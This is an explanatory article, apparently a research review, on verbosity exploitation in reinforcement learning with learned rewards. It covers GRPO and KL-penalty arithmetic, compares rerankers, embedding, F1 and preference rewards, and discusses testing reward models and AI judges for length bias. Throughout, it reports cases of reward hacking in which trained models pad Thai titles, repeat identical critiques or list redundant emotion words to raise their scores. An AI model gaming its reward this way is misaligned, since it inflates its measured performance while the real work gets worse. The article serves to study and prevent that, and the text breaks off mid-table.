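# Verbosity exploitation in reinforcement learning with learned rewards, and how to recover fluency afterwards

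## Training a language model against a learned score

In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write Thai titles for Chinese news. During part of the training, a second model scored each title's relevance to the Chinese source, and a higher score meant a higher reward. At the end of that part, the model's titles averaged 531.7 characters, while the reference titles averaged 162.1.

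Verbosity exploitation is a common fault of language models trained with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each one, and shifts toward the outputs that scored well. For mathematics or code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer. No such check exists for a title, a summary or a chat reply, so developers use another trained model to supply the score. This learned reward only approximates what people want. If it scores long text slightly too high, the model in training learns to write longer text, often with repetition and filler, and its score rises as the writing gets worse. Developers can choose or correct the reward before training, limit length during training, and repair the model afterwards with a short round of training on clean examples.

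### The policy and its reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special token that ends the output. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output, so the model defines a probability distribution over outputs for each input, or prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewards for reasoning steps, points out that the probability of the ending token at each position controls how long an output runs. The policy has no separate setting for length, so training that makes stopping slightly less likely at every position makes the model's outputs longer.

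Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example outputs token by token. The examples have the right length and format, so SFT teaches both directly. Its limits are mostly practical. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that good examples are expensive to write, that qualities such as tone rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

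Comparisons of that kind are the raw material of a preference reward model. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a model learns to assign each response a score r that accounts for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ beats y₂ for prompt x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of winning. If the first response leads by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard fitting procedure, which adjusts the reward model to minimize the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice in each recorded pair. The reward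 model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

Preference data usually records which of two responses a rater chose, but not why. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second reply, which was correct and also many times longer. A reward model fitted to thousands of such pairs must estimate from the statistics alone how much length contributed to the raters' choices, and that estimate can be wrong.

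The other kind of learned reward in common use is the semantic reward, which scores how well an output matches the meaning of a source or reference text. One way to build it is with a reranker, a model that reads a query and a candidate text together and scores the candidate's relevance. The reranker behind the Thai titles answers yes or no, and the reward is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two:

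reward = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where the z values are the model's raw scores for the two words. A cheaper way is embedding similarity. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Both kinds of semantic reward can compare texts in different languages, so training can proceed without a reference output for every prompt.

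### From scores to updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for turning scores into changes in the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, and the reward model scores them all. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

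Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. Each update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable, within a limit on how far it can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question.

A group of four outputs with rewards of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.74 has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.054, so the advantages are roughly −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and +1.67. If the rewards were a tenth as far apart, the advantages would be the same. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, lists this among the algorithm's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the outputs barely differ. If all four outputs are equally good but the reward model adds a little to the score for each extra word, length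 alone determines the advantages, no matter how small the addition is.

*Cliff* derives a related result for rewards that mark answers only as correct or incorrect. Under GRPO, the net pressure toward longer outputs is positive if and only if the correct answers in a group are longer on average than the incorrect ones. This is because advantages within a group sum to zero, so the sum of advantage times length is positive exactly when reward and length are positively correlated. The same arithmetic applies to learned rewards, which meet the condition more easily because a learned reward that favors long text creates the correlation itself, whereas an answer check gives a padded wrong answer no credit.

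### The KL penalty

Most training runs add a cost for straying from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The cost is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an output than the reference model does. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

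Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. GRPO puts the penalty directly into its loss, whereas earlier methods subtracted it from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient at 0.04.

The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact form:

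policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by the exponential of reward over β. With β at 0.05, if one output scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies.

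### What a small payment per token buys

The same formula shows how far a slight length bias can carry. Suppose that, for some prompt, the lengths of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose too that the reward pays γ for every token, and that the rest of the reward has nothing to do with length. The optimum multiplies the probability density of each length ℓ by exp(γℓ/β), which gives

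density of ℓ ∝ exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2σ²) + γℓ/β)

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of μ + γσ²/β. Lamparth and colleagues use the general version, in which the reward is linear in several correlated features.

With hypothetical values of γ = 0.002, σ = 80 and β = 0.05, the mean length rises by 0.002 × 6,400 / 0.05 = 256 tokens. The bias behind this increase is mild. A bonus of 0.002 per token adds 0.2 to the reward for 100 extra tokens, which by the Bradley-Terry formula shifts an even choice to about 55 to 45. Few people reading a sample of comparisons would notice that shift. Yet the bias moves the average output by more than three standard deviations, to a length that the reference model almost never produced. The move adds 5.12 to the KL divergence, which becomes a penalty of 0.256 after multiplication by β, but the extra tokens add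 0.512 to the reward.

The rise is proportional to γ and to the square of σ, and inversely proportional to β. If the reference model's lengths varied half as much, with σ at 40, the same bias would add only 64 tokens. The bias therefore adds the most length on tasks where the reference model's response lengths already vary widely. Doubling β would halve the padding, but it would also halve the gain in quality if the reward for quality is linear too, because the penalty applies equally to both changes.

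Real runs differ from this calculation because lengths cannot fall below zero, the learned reward per extra token does not stay constant, and training normally stops well before the optimum. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group before applying β, which raises the effective reward per extra token wherever the standard deviation is less than 1. The calculation is useful for seeing what makes the problem larger or smaller, but it is a poor forecast of any particular run.

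### Padding and length that earns its place

In verbosity exploitation, a policy raises its reward by writing longer or padded text without a matching gain in quality. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes stylistic shortcuts, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. The padding it describes consists of repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases.

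The words "without a matching gain" matter because a policy may have good reason to write more. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) observes that extra tokens may be redundant or may carry useful reasoning and detail. For example, adding the name of the company involved makes a title longer and better. The test is whether quality rises when length does. Quality has to be measured by something other than the training reward, since a reward that favors length will score every addition as an improvement.

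Weng and colleagues' own experiments illustrate the test. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, against a preference reward model, and its average score on three benchmarks rose from 20.46 to 32.04 while its outputs grew from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. Another run used the same reward but gave extra credit to the shorter outputs among those the reward already favored. It scored 32.28 with 2,845 tokens, so about a third of the first run's tokens had contributed nothing to the average. The shorter outputs did better at creative writing and slightly worse at following instructions.

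Sometimes the length is needed. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening the answers of models trained on mathematics. The reward came from checking answers rather than from a learned model, but accuracy is a clean measure of quality. A hard cap of about 4,000 tokens during training cut answers on MATH500, a set of mostly moderate problems, from 5,788 tokens to 1,438, while accuracy slipped only from 87.2% to 86.5%. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the same cap cut answers from 12,885 tokens to 3,419, and accuracy fell from 41.0% to 32.5%. The cap removed mostly waste on MATH500, but on AIME it removed reasoning that the model was using. Some of the length on AIME was still dispensable, since a gentler method, which scaled each reward down according to relative length, reached 44.0% with 8,760 tokens.

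Excess length is simpler to measure when a task has a clear minimum length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) takes prompts that call for a brief reply, sets each prompt's baseline at the length of the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, and counts the characters beyond it. Without this baseline, a character count would include necessary content as well as padding. The method works well for news titles and much less well for open-ended advice.

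### Over-optimization in general

Padding is one instance of a broader pattern, in which training against a learned score eventually lowers the quality that the score is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of this pattern. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training was too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

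For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1, and training past that point lowers the gold score. Using larger reward models or training them on more comparisons raised the highest gold score a policy could reach. The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

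*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. The gain over the reference policy grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They derived the rule from a simplified mathematical model and then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, where it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12%.

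Both studies define true quality as the score of another reward model, the gold model. This made the experiments affordable, but if the gold model itself favors long answers, the results count padding as a real improvement. Measured quality could then peak after human readers would have started to object.

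## Choosing the reward: which learned scores pay for length

The earlier calculation of average length under a KL penalty assumed that each token adds γ to the reward. Developers rarely build in this per-token bonus on purpose. It arises when longer text contains more of whatever the score counts and the score deducts little or nothing for the rest of the text. Developers can often see this from the score's definition before training.

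### Coverage and the cost of padding

Suppose a news article contains five facts, and a policy writes three candidate summaries. The short one states four of the facts and nothing else. The padded one states all five and adds five remarks unrelated to the article. The repetitive one states the same four facts as the short one, three times each.

Recall is the share of the article's facts that appear in the summary. Precision is the share of the summary's statements that match a fact in the article. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. A simple similarity score represents each text as a vector of counts, one for each distinct statement, and is the cosine of the angle between the summary's vector and the article's. Real encoders build their vectors in a more complicated way, but the simple version is enough to show how extra text can change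 the angle.

| Summary | Recall | Precision | F1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: four facts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Padded: five facts, five unrelated remarks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Repetitive: four facts, three times each | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The padded summary ranks first on recall but last on F1 and similarity, because an extra sentence can lower those two scores but not recall. Suppose we add one sentence to the short summary, and that sentence may contain the missing fifth fact. With recall as the reward, even a 5% chance that it does raises the expected reward by 0.01. With F1, the reward rises from 0.89 to 1.00 if the sentence contains the fact and falls to 0.80 if it doesn't, so adding the sentence raises the expected reward only if the chance is above 44%. For the similarity score, the threshold is about 47%.

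A one-sided score such as recall rewards long, speculative text. Within a GRPO group, the outputs that mention more facts are usually longer, so reward correlates positively with length, which is the condition under which GRPO makes outputs longer.

The two-sided scores, F1 and similarity, penalize padding that adds something new, but in this example they don't penalize repetition. The repetitive summary is three times as long as the short summary and gets the same result in every column. A cosine depends on a vector's direction and not on its size, and repeating everything equally leaves the direction unchanged.

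### Rerankers

In the Thai title experiment, Su and colleagues gave the reranker the Chinese source as the query and the Thai title as the candidate, and used its normalized probability of "yes" as the reward. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, the result depends only on the gap between two raw scores, in this case those for "yes" and "no". When the "yes" score is 4 higher, the reward is already 0.98.

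Rerankers come from search, where a long document that contains the answer is still a good result. A relevance score therefore behaves much like recall. It rises as the candidate mentions more of the source, and it doesn't account for whether the candidate is too long. Su and colleagues attribute their padded titles to this effect, since longer titles could cover more of the source and so scored higher, even as fluency and format got worse. The average of 531.7 characters came from a run whose reward already included penalties for length and repetition. Replacing GRPO with a variant called Dr. GRPO still produced titles averaging 708.9 characters, which suggests that the fault lay mainly in the reward.

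The shape of the formula may add to the problem late in training. Even when every title in a group scores 0.98 or more, GRPO magnifies the tiny differences between their scores. If those differences come mostly from how many minor details each title mentions, these details determine the update.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding reward compares the output with another text, usually a reference answer but sometimes the source. The basic score, s, is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

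Raw cosines tend to be high for any two texts on the same subject, so developers often reshape them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, use a threshold τ, set at about the level that the model reaches after its first round of SFT:

reward = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

With τ at 0.5, a similarity of 0.6 becomes a reward of 0.2, and a similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.6. Under GRPO, subtracting τ and dividing by 1 − τ doesn't change the advantages if every output in a group is above the threshold, because GRPO normalizes rewards within the group. Outputs below the threshold all get zero, so the policy isn't rewarded for improvements that stay below it. If the reward has other terms, the rescaling also gives similarity more weight relative to them.

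Another correction subtracts a baseline that depends on the output. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, and rewarded

4 × [cos(output, reference) − cos(output, average explanation)]

where the average explanation is the mean vector of a random set of explanations from the dataset. They introduced the subtraction to spread out scores that were all high. It probably also discourages stock phrases, since generic text moves an output toward the average explanation and so increases the amount subtracted. A constant baseline could not do this, because GRPO would cancel it.

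The full reward also included points for the right answer and the required format. Three language models then compared explanations from the trained models in pairs, and the model trained with the similarity reward had the highest Elo rating, 1554. The model trained with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the reference, had a rating of 1507, and the one trained with a language model as the judge had 1481. The 47-point lead over ROUGE-L is modest, equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons. Accuracy on the questions was almost identical, at 58.1% for similarity and 58.0% for the other two.

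The encoder's input limit also affects length. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) used the cosine similarity between the model's answer and a human-written one as the reward. One of its encoders cut every text off after 512 tokens, while the policy could write up to 4,096, so padding after the 512th token could not lower the similarity score. As a precaution, the paper subtracted 1 from the reward when an answer repeated a passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference, although training stayed stable without this penalty. The method worked well as a substitute for SFT. With the small encoder as reward, a 7-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, against 21.0% for SFT on the same data.

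### The reranker against the embedding

Su and colleagues also tried an embedding reward on the Thai titles, replacing the reranker with cosine similarity from Qwen3-8B-Embedding, a general-purpose encoder. The outputs were much shorter because, as in the toy example, extra text does not necessarily bring a title closer to a fixed reference and can move it away. But the policy also learned less from the embedding reward. The embedding scores bunched between 55 and 70, apparently on a scale of 100, while the reranker separated good titles from bad ones more clearly. After the recovery pass, the policy trained with the reranker was better.

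When scores fall in a narrow range, the differences due to quality shrink, but the random noise may not. GRPO can correct for the narrow range by rescaling the scores, but this stretches the noise along with the signal. Suppose one title should score 3 points higher than another, and each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The worse title then outscores the better one about one time in four. If the true gap were 30 points with the same noise, this would essentially never happen.

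The comparison is weak evidence for a general rule. The only figure Su and colleagues give is the score range of 55 to 70, and they don't quantify the reduction in length or the loss in quality. If the embedding run also kept the main run's length penalty, that penalty would have weighed more heavily against scores packed into 15 points than against the reranker's wider range, and could have caused part of the shortening.

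### An embedding reward for Tibetan

Zhang and colleagues ran a better-documented test of an embedding reward on Tibetan, which has too little data to support a strong reranker. They first trained Qwen3-4B with two passes of SFT on 5,000 Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs, enough for it to write reliably in Tibetan script. They then ran GRPO for one pass over about 90,000 further examples, sampling eight outputs per prompt. The reward used a version of CINO, an encoder for China's minority languages, that they had trained on Chinese–Tibetan pairs to give translations similar embeddings. It was 1.5 times the rescaled similarity, plus 1 point if the output was wholly in the right language.

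BLEU-4, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a reference translation, rose from 0.395 to 0.452, and embedding similarity rose from 0.559 to 0.716. The BLEU gain is more informative because training rewarded similarity. In a parallel experiment on Tibetan headlines, with about 15,000 training examples, ROUGE-L rose from 0.220 to 0.253 and similarity from 0.577 to 0.640.

They also added a length constraint to the translation reward. Translation quality did not improve, and the model's score on CMRC, a Chinese reading comprehension test, fell by about 2 points. These results are consistent with a reward that padding did not increase, in which case the constraint had little to correct and could still do harm. But they are weak evidence that embedding rewards discourage padding, because the cap of 256 tokens per output left little room for it.

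Replacing the similarity reward with BLEU also lowered final similarity, from 0.716 to 0.638, and using both lowered it to 0.618. These comparisons somewhat favor the embedding reward, because similarity is also the evaluation metric. When the language check was removed from the combined reward, the policy often mixed Chinese into its Tibetan, and similarity dropped to 0.231. With a multilingual encoder, text in the wrong language can still score well if its meaning is right, so the check is necessary even when length is under control.

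On translation, ordinary SFT on all the same data reached a BLEU of 0.601 and a similarity of 0.828, beating reinforcement learning even on similarity, which the reward measured. A language-model judge preferred SFT's translations 59.2% of the time, against 33.5% for reinforcement learning. But SFT caused more forgetting, with a CMRC average of 41.8 against 47.0 for the model trained with the embedding reward. On headlines, where many wordings can be right, the judge preferred the reinforcement-learning model by 51.2% to 35.1%, although SFT had the higher ROUGE-L. The embedding reward is therefore most useful for open-ended tasks, or where the model must keep its other skills.

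Su and colleagues later reported the same Tibetan result to four digits but described the data split differently, so it does not count as a second experiment. They added a run that used the Chinese source as the reference instead of the Tibetan translation. BLEU was again 0.452 and similarity was 0.701, so the policy learned about as much without seeing a reference translation during reinforcement learning. However, the encoder had learned from translations in the same collection of captions, so the method still needed parallel text for the reward model instead of the policy.

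### Counting matches when duplicates are free

Some learned rewards use a model to extract items from the output, match them with items in a reference, and compute recall or F1, rather than producing a single judgment of similarity. Two experiments show how the policy can inflate such a score.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to critique two responses and then choose the better one. A model can choose correctly for bad reasons, so they added a reward for agreement between its critiques and those of human raters. To select a measure of agreement, they labeled 49 sample critiques by hand as right or wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted all the points, recall classified 46 critiques correctly and F1 classified 42. When Gemini extracted only the core points, F1 classified 45 correctly.

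Recall looked best on these fixed samples but failed in training. The model learned to write many critiques, since each one might match a human point and none was penalized. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The researchers settled on F1 over the core points, which penalizes critiques that match nothing, but in long runs the model exploited that reward too. It repeated identical critiques, its outputs became excessively long, and it chose the better response less often even as the reward for its critiques rose.

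A likely explanation is that repetition can offset mistakes. If a model makes two valid points and two invalid ones, its precision is 0.5. If it states each valid point five times and the scorer counts every copy, precision becomes 10/12, or 0.83, with no improvement in the critique. The remedy was to instruct the scoring model to check first whether the critiques repeated the same argument.

Merging duplicates prevents this trick but can allow another. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model to list the emotions that a person shows in a video. The reward is an F1 score computed after grouping words with the same meaning, so "happy", "joyful" and "happiness" count as one prediction. Grouping is sensible for grading, because a model should not lose points for choosing a synonym. But when the score is used as a training reward, adding synonyms does not lower it, and each additional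 word is another chance to match the correct label. The policy learned to produce long lists of redundant emotion words.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties on the number of words, and each one stopped the overlong lists. The model scored 68.39 on the test set without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one, so the extra words added less than a point even on the metric that rewarded them. The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate during training, so they recommend the two milder ones. They recorded only whether output was overlong, so their results do not show how much shorter the lists became.

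### Scores trained on human judgments

A preference reward model scores an answer without comparing it to a fixed source or reference, so its definition doesn't determine whether extra text should raise the score. The model learns this from people's choices, which often favor longer answers. Li and colleagues, whose length caps for mathematics appear in the previous section, also trained chat models with this kind of feedback. Under plain GRPO, the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of difficult chat prompts grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, rising throughout the run.

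*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of a preference reward model with other learned scores. They built PrefBERT, a small scoring model with 150 million parameters, and trained it on 19,000 answers, each with a reference answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5. PrefBERT takes the reference and the new answer together and predicts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a preference reward model, it has a reference for comparison, and unlike an embedding reward, it has learned from ratings which differences from the reference matter.

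They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO four times on the same mix of open-ended questions, changing only the reward. The four rewards were PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares texts through embeddings of their tokens), and a preference reward model with 3 billion parameters. The prompt asked for concise answers in every run. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 of the prompts without seeing which model had written them.

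| Reward | Words per answer | GPT-4 rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Preference reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

Training with the preference reward model nearly quadrupled the length of the answers. By step 60 the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and its reward stopped rising at that point. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers as highly as those from training with PrefBERT, so its ratings alone would not have separated the two rewards. The human raters placed the answers well below the starting model's. They objected to the wordiness and found the answers incomplete, perhaps because some broke off at the limit.

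Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward made answers slightly shorter, but the policy learned little. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25, and GPT-4 rated both models below the model before training. Many answers were generic, and some defined the terms in a question without answering it. Pappone and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERTScore outperformed ROUGE as a reward for summarization, but it gave the policy little to learn from on these longer, freer answers.

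PrefBERT's lead in the human ratings calls for some caution because the raters were the authors and at least one of the reported averages must be wrong. The overall average is 3.36, but the averages for the three datasets are all between 3.5 and 3.6. The share of answers rated 4 or higher is a clearer comparison. It was 51% for PrefBERT, about 41% for both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and 38% for the starting model. Training with PrefBERT also raised the share of answers with structured formatting, such as headings and lists, from 29% to 81%. The raters often found these answers more readable, but so large a shift suggests that the score may reward formatting as well as substance.

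### What speaks for each reward

If reference answers and a few thousand quality ratings are available, the best-supported reward for open-ended writing is a small model trained on both. One such model, PrefBERT, improved the policy more than ROUGE-L or BERTScore did, and lengthened its answers far less than the preference reward model did. It also needed little compute. Training against the preference reward model took about ten hours longer, largely because the policy wrote longer answers.

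Embedding similarity is the natural choice when references exist but ratings do not. It takes one pass through an encoder and penalizes text that drifts from the reference. The encoder should suit the subject and the language. The specialized encoder worked for Tibetan, but the general one separated Thai titles poorly. The encoder's input limit should also cover the longest output the policy can generate. The reward still needs separate checks for repetition and for the wrong language.

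A reranker needs no reference, so it is useful when only source text is plentiful. In the Thai study, the policy learned more from the reranker than from the embedding, but it also padded its output severely. Based on that one study, a reranker can be a good choice if the developer plans to run a recovery pass afterwards, but a poor one if the policy will be used straight after reinforcement learning.

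Extracting and matching items suits tasks with a definite list of things to mention, because it shows which points an output covered and which it missed. F1 is safer to train on than recall, as long as the scorer doesn't count repeated points twice or accept unlimited synonyms without penalty. Recall is better used for evaluation, alongside a measure of length.

Preference reward models remain the practical option for general chat, which often has no reference answer to compare with and no list of facts to cover. They can score tone, tact and usefulness, which none of the matching scores measures directly. They also produced the largest increase in length in the PrefBERT comparison, so a developer who chooses one should expect to put effort into measuring how much it rewards length.

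## Testing a reward for length preference before training

The definition of a preference reward model does not show how length affects its scores, so the developer has to measure length bias by scoring responses of known length. The quickest measurements take minutes but can be badly misleading, and sometimes longer answers deserve their higher scores.

### Where the bias comes from

Raters choose the longer of two responses somewhat more than half the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer response won in three preference datasets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions; 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on technical answers decided the winner; and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote one reply to be good and the other bad.

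Some of this preference is sensible, because a longer answer has room for more facts. But Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that people struggle to evaluate complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness even when a shorter answer would be better.

Training the reward model can then exaggerate the preference for length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the raters had usually chosen the longer response. When the model strongly favored the response that raters had rejected, that response was nearly always the longer one. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and the model seems to have learned it from a small number of easy pairs.

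Ordinary validation is unlikely to reveal a reward model's preference for length. As Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Loose lips sink ships*, the held-out pairs reflect the raters' own preference for length, so a reward model can do well on them by using length as a shortcut.

### A reward based on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a preference reward model, came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Average output length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They then grouped the outputs from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band. With length held constant, only 2% of the rise in reward remained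 on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where outputs were already close to the length limit before training.

They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language models simulating human raters compared each trained model with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates and, in brackets, the average output lengths in tokens.

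| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training, longest of 8 SFT samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gain from the learned one. The last row suggests that this wasn't simply because the simulated raters favored long text. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the output of the policy trained on length, yet it won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy away from repetitive filler, so it had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

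Later work has found length bias in other kinds of reward, and much weaker or reversed bias in some newer reward models. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. For preference reward models, Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt, and found averages of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on their three datasets. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and one older one on prompts from AlpacaEval, and found averages from −0.06 to +0.17. The drop is large, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and the models that wrote the responses differed.

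### AI judges as raters

Many developers now use a language model instead of people to choose the better response, either to label training pairs or to supply the reward directly. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's choices with human ones on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with the human rater when that rater had chosen the longer response, and agreed much less often when the rater had chosen the shorter one. They defined verbosity bias as

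(disagreement rate when the human chose the shorter response) − (disagreement rate when the human chose the longer one)

The length bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. The human raters also tended to choose longer responses, so these figures measure the models' bias beyond that of the raters.

Saito and colleagues point out that the metric records which response was longer but not by how much. It can also be positive for a judge that always identifies the better response. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and human raters choose wrongly 20% of the time regardless of length. A perfect judge would then disagree with 27% of the raters' choices of the shorter response and 14% of their choices of the longer one, for a bias score of 0.13. GPT-4's score is well above that, but human error could still account for part of it.

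Recent tests of length preference in AI judges give very different results. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, even though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, that share fell to 57%. They measured the judges' consistency rather than their agreement with people, so the results do not show how often the longer summary deserved to win.

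*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. A positive score means the judge favored the longer response. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but warns against generalizing from that one setting. GPT-4o-mini had the highest bias there, at 0.010, and was also one of the four judges in the summary experiment, where length was clearly linked to winning for every judge. A good result on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will behave on a different task.

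### Correlation over a whole dataset

The test that takes the least compute is to score a large set of responses and correlate reward with length. Shen and colleagues did this with 4,000 outputs from one SFT model and found that rewards rose strongly with length. A developer who already has the responses needs only one scoring pass.

But this pooled correlation mixes differences between responses to the same prompt with differences between prompts. In the invented example below, a reward model scores four responses to each of three prompts, with the responses listed from shortest to longest.

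| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 40, 80, 120, 160 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Everyday advice | 160, 200, 240, 280 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.8 |
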